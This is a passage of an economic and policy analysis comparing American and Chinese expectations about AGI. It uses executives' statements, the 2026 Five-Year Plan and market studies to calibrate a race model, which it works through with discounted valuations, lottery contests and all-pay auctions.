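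The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. It can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks rather than one. China's top leaders first used it after a Politburo meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, described it as the opposite of specialised AI. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth the size of American clusters at the time.

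The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to dismiss. In it, the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", using the same Chinese term. The next sentence deals with general-purpose large models and models for particular industries. Qian argues that the government would not treat AGI and general-purpose models as separate subjects if it meant the same thing by both. This is a good argument against reading the term as just "general-purpose AI". But exploring pathways is a modest commitment, the passage gives no date, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

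Qian thinks scientists, rather than top leaders, introduced the phrase that ended up in the plan. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng holds that an AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The plan's other priorities, such as swarms of AI agents and the joint development of general and specialised models, also resemble ideas that leading Chinese scientists had put forward in 2024 and 2025. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

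Chinese officials have more immediate problems for AI to solve. Qian suspects that the state supports robotics because of low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, says that getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand story of AGI. Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei takes a similar view. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" over AI, which could be a sincere policy or a way to avoid alarming Washington.

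In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate on these questions between a believer and a sceptic. It sided with the sceptic, most clearly on government policy, where it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The 2026 plan weakens the sceptic's argument about the term "AGI" but not the conclusion about timing.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The two Chinese executives usually cited as exceptions are Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu, who control quite different amounts of money. Liang runs DeepSeek, a laboratory he financed for years from his hedge fund. Wu runs Alibaba, one of the biggest builders of data centres in China.

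The best evidence for Liang's views is a transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked in July. In a Chinese business newspaper, 李 and 温 (2026), *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the contents. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, according to Fortune (2026), and The Low Down, which translated part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed it either. It has some independent support, since SCMP cited a source in June, before the leak, who said that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at an online meeting in May. Fortune also reports that DeepSeek suspended a later funding deal partly because online reports of his comments had frustrated him. The transcript is probably reliable on the general drift of his remarks, but may not give his exact words.

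Liang described AI development as a staircase. Last year's step was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem before answering. This year's is agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The next is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its makers finish training it. After that, he expects a model that can do everything people can do and develop its own next version. Robots come last. He told investors that this progress has no critical point, but that it is not a straight line because AI will speed up AI research.

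This is close to the theory that Qian attributes to the American laboratories, but it has no timeline. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, Liang gave no date and said that nobody had found a method that really worked. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that he doesn't sound like a man racing against time, and adds that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

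Liang also has an unusual view of the prize. In 虎嗅's transcript, he says he has no doubt that AGI has huge commercial value, but he does not believe that large-model companies can keep most of the profit. He expects several of them to survive, separated only by cost and a little time, and thinks Anthropic's lead in coding agents will soon disappear. He told investors that a company trying to keep all the gains would fail. He also said that if AI produces many companies worth a trillion, he would like DeepSeek to be one of them.

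In a race model the prize is what the winner gains beyond what it would gain anyway. Liang could expect AGI as early as Altman does and still put a much lower value on getting there first. A question about dates alone would miss this difference, and it may well be a larger one than any disagreement about the year. (Some of it could be salesmanship of an odd kind, since DeepSeek gives its models away and needs a reason why that is good business.)

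In early 2025 Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal and defined it as AI able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. Since wages make up half of world GDP, he said, AGI would create the world's largest industry. Taken literally, his figures imply that AGI could do work worth 40 per cent of world output, which is not the same as the gain to the company that builds it. In September 2025 Wu said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that superintelligence would follow, according to ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025). The newsletter described this as the first serious case of a major Chinese technology company preaching superintelligence. In the same speech Wu forecast more than $4 trillion of AI investment worldwide over five years, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025).

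A year later, at the same annual conference, Wu said the path to superintelligence was becoming clearer, Lianhe Zaobao reports. He estimated that machines now do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as people and would eventually do over 1,000 times as much. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for Alibaba's chosen route and says the company plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

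Yet Wu gave more ordinary reasons for building data centres. He said that customers' demand for AI was very strong and that Alibaba wanted its cloud to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 to meet it. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the same audience that AI was moving from frontier breakthroughs to creating value at scale in real settings, according to IT之家's *阿里吴泳铭* (2026). Wu also admitted that the defining product of the machine-intelligence era had not yet appeared, and compared today's AI coding tools to the first electric lights (北京商报, *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*, 2026). At an Alibaba Cloud event in July, the company's technology chief spoke about customers who would pay for finished tasks instead of computing time (赵, *阿里云WAIC论坛*). Judged by the July event alone, Alibaba would count as an application company.

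So Alibaba's budget is as ambiguous as an American cloud company's. A belief in superintelligence or unmet customer demand could explain it, and Wu cites both.

### Other Chinese companies and their investors

Other Chinese founders talk about AGI, too. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and most of them are no more specific about timing. The founder of Zhipu, now Z.ai, has talked about research on superintelligence. By contrast, Robin Li of Baidu says that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. ChinaTalk reports that 01.AI has backed away from building its own foundation models.

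Chinese investors were cautious in early 2025. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI delusional before he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". Liang complained that investors wanted quick returns. No major Chinese start-up apart from DeepSeek was valued above $3.3 billion.

By June 2026 DeepSeek had raised $7 billion at a valuation of about $52 billion, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Its founder, Liang, told investors he hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers this year. The valuation is more than a hundred times that figure, so the deal is a bet on something much bigger than current sales. But Liang put up about 40 per cent of the money himself, which makes the deal better evidence of his conviction than of a change in Chinese investors' views generally.

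Outside analysts still expect China to make its money from AI applications. According to am730's *雲棲大會杭州開幕 阿里國產晶片真武V900 料明年首季量產* (2026), Morgan Stanley estimates that China's consumer AI revenue could grow from about 54 billion yuan this year to 294 billion in 2030. It thinks the country's strength is in building AI into everyday activities such as shopping, not in leading the frontier. Even the 2030 figure is less than a third of what Rhodium expects Chinese firms to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, so consumer applications cannot justify that spending by themselves. Revenue from business customers might justify it, as might a belief that AI will bring much larger gains.

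### A slower route through robots

Qian mainly argues that many Chinese scientists do expect AGI, but by a longer route. An AI system would first learn from images and sound as well as text. It would then build a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Finally, it would get a body, act in the real world and learn from the results. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes nearly all of this as a closed loop. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University sees three stages, in which AI learns by interacting first with people, then virtual environments and finally the physical world. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, calls robotics crucial for AI to understand the physical world.

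A loop like this is slow because someone has to build the robots, and physical tasks take time. One robot can't fold a thousand shirts in the night it takes a laboratory to run a thousand coding experiments. Qian contrasts the months-long timelines of many American executives with a Chinese loop that is "far slower to close".

She also suggests that the theory is popular because it suits Chinese companies, which are short of computing power and strong in manufacturing. In the theory, factories matter more than chips, and Chinese chips have time to improve. American laboratories have plenty of chips and less manufacturing capacity, and their theory suits them too. This doesn't make either theory false, but both sides' forecasts may follow from their resources. If so, a modeller who treats beliefs as the cause of spending may have the order wrong.

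The robot route does not fit the two most openly ambitious Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, well. Liang excludes 3D and video generation from DeepSeek's work because he doesn't think they lead to greater intelligence, and he expects self-improving AI to come before robots. Qian reports that Wu thought AI could not complete the self-improvement loop on existing data alone and would need contact with the physical world. But in September 2026 Alibaba claimed that its Qwen3.8-Max model had run its own training experiments for over a month, with no human involvement, and raised its score on an independent index from 40 to 45. If the company's account is accurate, this is the software loop that the Americans describe.

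The disagreement about dates also comes partly from different definitions of AGI. An American and a Chinese researcher could agree that AI will do all office work by 2032 and all housework by 2042, but the American might say AGI arrives in 2032 while the Chinese researcher, who thinks intelligence needs a body, says 2042. In a race model, the relevant date is when being first starts to bring an advantage. That could be 2032 for a software company and 2042 for a country that wants robots in its factories, so a modeller needs to ask what each side hopes to do with AGI before using its date.

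### Does silence mean disbelief?

Some Chinese laboratories do the same kind of work as American ones but describe it in different terms. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training, and claimed that the system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian considers both to be attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the term. State-backed laboratories have a reason to describe their research in terms of AI Plus, which the government has promised to support. Counting Chinese organisations' mentions of AGI will therefore underestimate how many of them are working towards it.

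This doesn't prove that they believe in AGI. As Qian herself points out, coding tools are useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence. A company that expected only better software would build them too. Their silence is also consistent with either belief.

Public statements about AGI can be weak evidence of what people believe, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the head of a Chinese laboratory expects AGI within ten years. A believer would say so publicly six times out of ten, and a non-believer three times out of ten, because it helps to raise money. If the head says so, the chance that he believes it rises to 67 per cent. If he says nothing, it falls to 36 per cent. Now suppose that in America nine believers in ten say they expect AGI, and so do seven non-believers in ten. Starting from the same 50 per cent,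 an American's statement raises the chance only to 56 per cent. On these assumptions, talk about AGI is weaker evidence of belief in America, where it is more common.

How actors spend money is better evidence of what they expect. In ChinaTalk's debate, the strongest argument that Chinese actors don't believe AGI is near comes from how China used its chips. By some estimates, it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but it spread them over many small clusters, a lot of them underused. The sceptic argues that someone would have pooled the chips if an investor or the government had been convinced that AGI was near. The believer answers that export controls explain the absence of big clusters. Liang's account supports this for DeepSeek, which he said could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan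 it had raised. But one company's shortage doesn't explain why so many chips across the country were underused.

ChinaTalk suggested that a real shift would be under way if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and also changed their public tone. Alibaba has since changed its tone. Qian, writing after the March 2026 plan, still found a movement led by scientists and companies, with no Manhattan Project behind it.

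### Ranges for each side

For each side's timing, a race model needs the chance that AGI arrives within some period and the likely year if it does. The ranges below use 2045 as the end of the period. They are judgements of what each group seems to expect, based on the statements above, and are neither published estimates nor predictions of what will happen.

| Group | Chance of AGI by 2045 | Likely year if it comes | Main evidence |
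|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratories | 80–95% | 2028–2032 | Executives' dated targets for automated research |
| American cloud companies and investors | 40–80% | 2030–2040 | Budgets, company valuations, outside analysts |
| US federal government | 40–80% | no date | Language about size in the AI Action Plan |
| Chinese companies that name AGI as their goal | 70–95% | 2030–2038 | Similar theory to the Americans', less computing power |
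| Other Chinese companies and investors | 20–60% | 2033–2042 | Emphasis on applications and current customers |
| Chinese government | 20–60% | 2035–2042 | Five-Year Plan, AI Plus, scientists' briefings |
| **United States, combined** | 50–90% | 2028–2038 | |
| **China, combined** | 30–70% | 2032–2042 | |

The combined American range gives more weight to the cloud companies, because they spend most of the money, but it keeps the laboratories' early dates, because the cloud companies are building largely for them. The early end assumes that Altman's 2028 target is met and that AGI follows at once. His target is the best-documented figure in the table, but it is a weak forecast. The late end allows ten years for other abilities to catch up with coding, and the 50 per cent leaves room for doubters like LeCun. Both figures are uncertain, because large American cloud companies can justify their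 budgets without saying when they expect AGI.

The evidence that the Chinese government does not expect AGI soon is fairly strong, since its plans, its spending and the accounts of Chan, Qian and ChinaTalk all support this, but the evidence for any particular probability is weak. The Chinese figures here are not based on a survey asking Chinese researchers for dates and probabilities, which would be much better evidence than speeches by people who need to finance companies or please ministries.

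The two combined ranges overlap between 50 and 70 per cent and between 2032 and 2038. A calibration should therefore include a case in which both sides hold the same beliefs about timing, as well as the case the usual story suggests. The overlap is partly due to the limited evidence for the Chinese range. None of the Chinese officials and executives above named a year for AGI, so that range is inferred from the route they expect AI to take.

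## How do these expectations become numbers in a model?

The ranges above give each side a chance of AGI by 2045 and a likely year, but a contest needs one number per side: its valuation of the prize today. To get it, take what a side expects to gain from being first on the day AGI arrives, multiply by the probability that AGI arrives at all, and mark the result down for the wait. In symbols:

v = W × p × e^(−rT)

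Here W is the value of being first, p is the probability that AGI arrives, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until arrival. The discount factor, e^(−rT), is the value today of one dollar received in T years. Discounting is continuous, so a rate of 10 per cent here equals about 10.5 per cent compounded yearly.

The probability p is only the chance that AGI arrives. The contest in the model already determines each side's chance of getting there first, so a modeller who included that chance in p would count it twice.

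The baseline for the calculations below gives both sides a value of being first of $20 trillion and a discount rate of 10 per cent. They differ in probability and date:

- United States: v_US = $20tn × 0.5 × e^(−0.1 × 5) = $20tn × 0.5 × 0.607 = $6.07tn
- China: v_CN = $20tn × 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × 10) = $20tn × 0.2 × 0.368 = $1.47tn

The American valuation is 4.1 times the Chinese one. The difference in probability contributes a factor of 2.5 and the difference in dates a factor of 1.65. The $20 trillion cancels out, so the ratio would be the same for any other figure that both sides shared.

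These are round numbers for illustration, and they fit the evidence on beliefs only loosely. The American probability is at the bottom of the combined American range of 50 to 90 per cent. The Chinese one is below the combined Chinese range of 30 to 70 per cent and matches only the most doubtful reading of the Chinese government and of companies that focus on applications. The implied dates, 2031 and 2036, are inside their ranges. The midpoints of the combined ranges (0.7 and 2033 for the United States, 0.5 and 2037 for China) give valuations of $6.95 trillion and $3.33 trillion, a ratio of only 2.1. The most extreme pairings give ratios from 12 down to 0.4, and a ratio below 1 means China values the prize more than America does.

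The formula also treats the date as known. Suppose China thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in eighteen. The average wait is still ten years, but the average discount factor is 0.49 instead of 0.37, and China's valuation rises by a third to $1.97 trillion. An early arrival adds more value than an equally late one takes away, so a side that is very unsure of the date should value the prize more than it would if it were certain of the average date.

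### What is it worth to be first?

In their RAND model, Abraham and colleagues give the country that gets AGI first a payoff A and the other country a payoff B, which it earns by adopting the technology later. The gap between them, A − B, drives the race. To use invented figures, if the winner gains $30 trillion and the loser $10 trillion, each country is racing for the $20 trillion difference.

Nearly all published estimates of AI's economic value measure something other than the value of winning the race. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 McKinsey figure of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year for the whole world. The baseline's $20 trillion falls inside that range by coincidence, since it is a single sum for one country. Much of the world total would also go to people regardless of who won. Goldman Sachs once forecast gains that don't require a country to build AI first. It estimated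 that widespread AI adoption over ten years would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, about the same in other rich economies, and 0.7 to 1.3 points in most emerging ones.

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the post-war American economy captured about 2.2 per cent of the total gains from innovation. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a permanent world gain of $20 trillion a year is worth $200 trillion, and 2.2 per cent of that is $4.4 trillion. But the baseline assumes that the winner gets 10 per cent.

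That could be too low. A country counts the gains of its workers and consumers as well as its inventors, and a lead that compounds might be much harder to copy than most inventions. Abraham and colleagues also list military advantage, strategic leverage and influence over standards, none of which is in the economic estimates. But it would be too high if Liang is right that model companies can't keep most of the profit.

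The closest published match to the baseline is another Goldman estimate. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reports that widespread adoption could add $20 trillion to the American economy, $8 trillion of it as income to owners of capital. Goldman's plausible range for that capital income is $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). The $8 trillion is already a present value, so it corresponds to v in the formula, and using it as W would discount it twice. The baseline American valuation of $6.07 trillion is about three-quarters of the $8 trillion. That is a lot for the advantage of being first alone, though Goldman was estimating the gains from generative AI, not AGI.

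People who expect more from AGI can reach far bigger numbers. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion a year. If the leader captured all of it, a head start of less than five months would be worth $20 trillion.

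Published work supports values of W from a few trillion dollars to well over $100 trillion. Giving both sides the same W keeps this uncertainty out of the ratio of their valuations, but it rules out by assumption the possibility that China expects to gain less from winning.

### The discount rate

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI infrastructure require a return of 15 per cent a year after inflation. They take the figure from the investment manager Vanguard, whose range is 10 to 25 per cent. For other capital they assume 5 per cent, and for the American stock market about 8 per cent, the sum of the 2.7 per cent yield on thirty-year inflation-protected government bonds and about 5 points for the risk of holding shares. The baseline's 10 per cent is at the bottom of Vanguard's range for AI and a little above the return they assume for the stock market.

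A good reason to keep the discount rate low is that the formula already allows for failure through p. Investors in risky ventures often demand high returns because many of those ventures fail, so a modeller who multiplies by a 50 per cent chance of AGI and then discounts at 25 per cent is probably counting some of the same risk twice.

A higher discount rate raises the ratio of the American valuation to the Chinese one, because it reduces the valuation more for the side that expects the longer wait. At 15 per cent, the American valuation falls to $4.72 trillion and the Chinese one to $0.89 trillion, and the ratio rises to 5.3. At 8 per cent, the ratio falls to 3.7.

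All these rates are American. The baseline also uses 10 per cent for China because there is no comparable Chinese estimate, and this is one of its weakest inputs. If the American rate stayed at 10 per cent, the ratio would be 6.8 with a Chinese rate of 15 per cent and 2.5 with a Chinese rate of 5 per cent. Either is possible, since a government that lends through state banks may accept low returns, while a private laboratory has to offer high ones. Raising China's rate from 10 to 15 per cent, with no change in beliefs about AI, lowers its valuation as much as cutting its probability of AGI from 20 to 12 per cent.

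### Can markets reveal what investors believe?

Investors risk money on their forecasts, so several economists have tried to infer from market prices what investors expect of AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from long-term interest rates. People who expect to be much richer, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have little reason to save. Either expectation makes savings scarce and raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so in an earlier forum post Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

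Halperin repeated the argument in March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The thirty-year real rate was 2.75 per cent that day, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what he would expect if investors foresaw growth of 30 per cent a year. He took this as evidence against such growth arriving soon, but said that growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect in interest rates. The baseline prize, about 13 per cent of American GDP for five years, is much smaller than his extreme case, so interest rates at this level don't refute it.

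The link between growth and interest rates is also looser than the simple version suggests. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only half a point because people who are very unsure about the future save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single growth forecast may not translate into a single interest rate.

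Interest rates can also move for strategic reasons. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people who expect whoever is richest when AI arrives to control the most automated labour. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates up without changing anyone's relative share. This is Alder and Birch's problem with savings in place of drilling. A high rate could therefore reflect a race as well as a growth forecast. The paper leaves differing beliefs about AI's arrival to later work.

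*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at changes in interest rates instead of their level. It measures how American government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner.

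The simple theory predicts the opposite for good news about growth. Using a standard model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss explanations in which investors became more optimistic. For example, AI gains might go to rich households that save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show which explanation is right.

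Kung, Lustig and Paron defend one of the optimistic explanations in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth speeds up, the government collects much more tax but spends only slightly more, so its debt becomes safer and yields can fall. By their estimate, an extra tenth of a point of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. Observed falls are far smaller, which fits a modest rise in optimism. A follow-up study by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall after releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi report, but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may be reacting to who will collect the gains as well as their size.

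Share prices respond more directly to AI profits, but they are no easier to interpret. Goldman analysts wrote in late 2025 that the rise in the value of AI-related companies was running "well ahead of the macro impact" and approaching the upper limit of plausible gains for the whole economy, according to Fortune (2025). This could mean that investors expected more than Goldman did, or that they were overpaying. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a price can be high because investors expect large profits, discount future profits lightly, or hope to resell at a higher price. They also review older theories in which investors disagree and pessimists can't easily bet against a share, so the optimists set its price. This is a problem for a model of differing beliefs, because the share price then reflects the beliefs of the most optimistic investors rather than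 the typical one.

A company's share price also reflects its chance of beating its rivals, which v leaves out. None of these studies infers Chinese beliefs from Chinese prices, so market evidence can at best inform the American half of the baseline.

### Many beliefs, one valuation

Spending depends on v, and many combinations of W, p and T give the same v. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a seven-year delay has about the same effect as halving the probability. Each row below is an example at that rate.

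| Side | Value of being first | Probability | Years to arrival | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, baseline | $20tn | 0.5 | 5 | $6.1tn |
| Bigger prize, less likely | $40tn | 0.25 | 5 | $6.1tn |
| Certain but later | $20tn | 1 | 11.9 | $6.1tn |
| China, baseline | $20tn | 0.2 | 10 | $1.5tn |
| American date, more doubt | $20tn | 0.12 | 5 | $1.5tn |
| American probability, later date | $20tn | 0.5 | 19.2 | $1.5tn |
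| American probability and date, smaller prize | $4.85tn | 0.5 | 5 | $1.5tn |

In the last row, China agrees with America about when AGI will come and how likely it is, but expects to gain only a quarter as much from being first. Like Birch without a refinery, it would spend exactly as much as the sceptic.

Wachter and Wachter run into the same ambiguity when they infer beliefs from American investment. Their study is the closest published parallel to using a race model to infer beliefs from investment. They compare the $2.45 trillion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are on course to spend between 2024 and 2027 with the $620 billion of AI capital they estimate the companies held before the boom. They calculate that AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive for that spending to break even.

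They get a single answer by assuming that the jump has already happened. If a further jump is only a possibility, a smaller but more likely jump can have the same effect as a larger but less likely one. In their formula, a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold jump raises the amount of AI capital that companies want by 78 per cent. Putting other values into the formula gives the same increase for a certain 1.8-fold jump or a 25 per cent chance of a 4.9-fold jump.

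The method also gives different answers for different companies, from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Part of that spread may come from Oracle's small starting point, but it is another reason not to assume that American companies share one belief. Wachter and Wachter add that companies racing for the same market may invest as if their shares will add up to more than the whole market. Total spending would then overstate what they believe about the technology, and a modeller who allowed for the race would infer a smaller jump from the same $2.45 trillion.

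## What follows if the two sides disagree about the size of the prize?

In the baseline, the United States values the prize at $6.07 trillion and China values it at $1.47 trillion. How much each side spends depends on whether outspending the other only improves the odds of winning, as in the lottery contest, or guarantees a win, as in the all-pay auction.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the whole race is a single period here. Each side decides once how much to spend in total, without seeing the other's decision, and then one of them wins. The amounts below are totals for the race, not annual figures. They are based on the baseline's round numbers, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

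### The lottery contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the lottery contest in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to capture a gain instead of producing one. In his standard solution, all players value the prize equally, and two such players each spend a quarter of its value. So Alder and Birch each spent 25 million dollars on a field they both valued at 100 million.

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, works out the case in which valuations differ. If the United States spends x_US and China spends x_CN, the American expected gain is

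v_US × x_US / (x_US + x_CN) − x_US

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, and the second is the cost. The United States should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to the first part. An extra American dollar raises the chance of winning by x_CN / (x_US + x_CN)², so American spending is right when

v_US × x_CN = (x_US + x_CN)²

The same reasoning for China gives v_CN × x_US = (x_US + x_CN)². The right-hand sides are identical, so v_US × x_CN must equal v_CN × x_US. Hence x_US / x_CN = v_US / v_CN, and the ratio of spending equals the ratio of valuations. Putting this back into either condition gives the amounts:

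- x_US = v_US² × v_CN / (v_US + v_CN)² = 6.07² × 1.47 / 7.54² = $953 billion
- x_CN = v_CN² × v_US / (v_US + v_CN)² = 1.47² × 6.07 / 7.54² = $231 billion

The United States accounts for 80% of total spending, so it has an 80% chance of winning. After paying for the race, the United States expects to gain $3.93 trillion and China $56 billion. China can't do better by changing its own budget. Doubling its spending would reduce its expected gain to about $18 billion, and halving it would reduce the gain to about $44 billion.

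Corchón proves that this equilibrium is the only one, so the calibration gives a single prediction for each set of inputs. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) states the result for any number of players and notes that at least two of them always spend something. In a lottery contest between two countries, China therefore always spends something, however little it expects from AGI, because a small amount buys a good chance of winning when the rival spends very little.

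The unequal valuations also affect what each side would accept to end the race. Corchón compares the contest with a free coin toss for the prize and finds that a player prefers the contest if its valuation is more than about 2.4 times its rival's. The American valuation is 4.1 times the Chinese one, so the United States would choose the race, which is worth $3.93 trillion to it, over the coin toss, which is worth $3.03 trillion. China would accept the coin toss, which is worth $736 billion to it. Both sides would gain from an agreement to halve their budgets, because the odds would stay at 80 to 20 and they would save $592 billion between them. But each would then gain by secretly spending more, so the agreement would need inspectors.

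### Why American optimism discourages China

Each side's best amount depends on what the other spends. For China it is

x_CN = √(v_CN × x_US) − x_US

Corchón points out that a rule of this kind neither always rises nor always falls. China's best amount rises with American spending until the United States spends a quarter of China's valuation, $368 billion, and falls after that. The United States spends $953 billion in the baseline, well past that point, so any further American spending makes China spend less. China's $231 billion is far below the American turning point of $1.52 trillion, a quarter of $6.07 trillion, so any further Chinese spending makes the United States spend more.

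If the American valuation doubled to $12.13 trillion, American spending would rise by only 23 per cent, to $1.17 trillion, and Chinese spending would fall from $231 billion to $142 billion. Economists call this fall the discouragement effect. If China's valuation doubled instead, to $2.94 trillion, Chinese spending would nearly triple to $647 billion and American spending would rise by 40 per cent, to $1.33 trillion. So the United States would raise its spending more if China became more optimistic about AGI than if the United States did. Dean Ball's worry about an "AGI-pilled" China makes sense in this model, at least as a worry about cost.

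The lower valuation also limits total spending. Adding the two amounts together gives

x_US + x_CN = v_CN × v_US / (v_US + v_CN)

The two sides' combined spending equals China's valuation of the prize, $1.47 trillion, multiplied by the American chance of winning, so it is always less than $1.47 trillion. If the United States alone spent that much, each dollar China spent would raise its chance of winning by an amount worth less than a dollar to it, so China would do best to spend nothing. The United States therefore never needs to spend more than $1.47 trillion, even if it expects AGI to be worth a hundred times as much.

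Disagreement therefore makes the race much cheaper. If China came to share the American valuation of the prize, each side would spend $1.52 trillion, raising the total from $1.18 trillion to $3.03 trillion, and each would have an even chance of winning.

If the two sides hold differing beliefs about the same prize, they can't both be right, and China loses more by being wrong than the United States does. If the prize is really worth $1.47 trillion to whoever wins it, as China thinks, the United States' expected gain from the race is $231 billion. It could have been $536 billion had the United States spent only $352 billion, so too much optimism costs it about $0.3 trillion. If the prize is worth $6.07 trillion, China's expected gain is $953 billion but could have been $2.21 trillion had it spent $1.45 trillion, a loss of about $1.3 trillion from too much doubt.

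A Chinese planner who noticed this might hedge. Giving the American view just a 10 per cent chance of being right would raise China's valuation to $1.93 trillion and its spending to $354 billion, about 50 per cent more than it spends in the baseline. China's actual spending may already include such a hedge. If so, a valuation inferred from that spending is an average of several views within China, and perhaps nobody there holds it.

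### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, a narrow lead wins the same prize as a wide one. This may be the better model if American laboratories are right that whoever starts the self-improvement loop first will keep extending its lead.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that no pair of fixed budgets can be an equilibrium here. If the United States planned to spend $500 billion, China could spend $501 billion and be certain to win a prize it values at $1.47 trillion. The United States would then want to spend $502 billion, and so on up to $1.47 trillion, where China would give up. But with China spending nothing, the United States would need only a token budget, and as soon as it cut back to that, China would return.

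The way out is for each side to be unpredictable. In equilibrium each side picks its budget at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between the amounts it might choose. (If one amount were better than another, the other side would drop the worse one.)

Suppose the United States' budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to v_CN, China's valuation. If China spends x, its chance of winning is x / v_CN. That chance is worth x to China, the same amount it spent, so China breaks even on average at any budget up to $1.47 trillion and has no reason to prefer one to another.

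For China, the calculation starts from what the United States can guarantee itself. By spending $1.47 trillion it wins for certain and gains v_US − v_CN, or $4.59 trillion. A smaller American budget x has to be just as good, which means that F(x), the chance that China spends x or less, must satisfy v_US × F(x) − x = v_US − v_CN. This gives

F(x) = (v_US − v_CN + x) / v_US

At x = 0 the result is 0.76, so China stays out of the race about three times in four. Otherwise, its budget is equally likely to be any amount up to $1.47 trillion.

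Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). That paper uses unequal valuations to explain why few groups lobby for political favours, and why those that do spend little compared with what is at stake.

The United States spends v_CN / 2 on average, or $736 billion. China spends the same average when it enters, but it enters only 24 per cent of the time, so its overall average is v_CN² / (2 × v_US), or $179 billion. When China enters, its budget comes from the same range as the American one and each side is equally likely to win. China therefore wins 12 per cent of the time, and the United States wins the other 88 per cent.

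| Baseline illustration, whole race | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | $953bn | $736bn on average |
| Chinese spending | $231bn | $179bn on average |
| Ratio of American to Chinese spending | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Total spending | $1,184bn | $914bn on average |
| American chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Chance that China spends nothing | 0 | 0.76 |
| American expected gain after costs | $3.93tn | $4.59tn |
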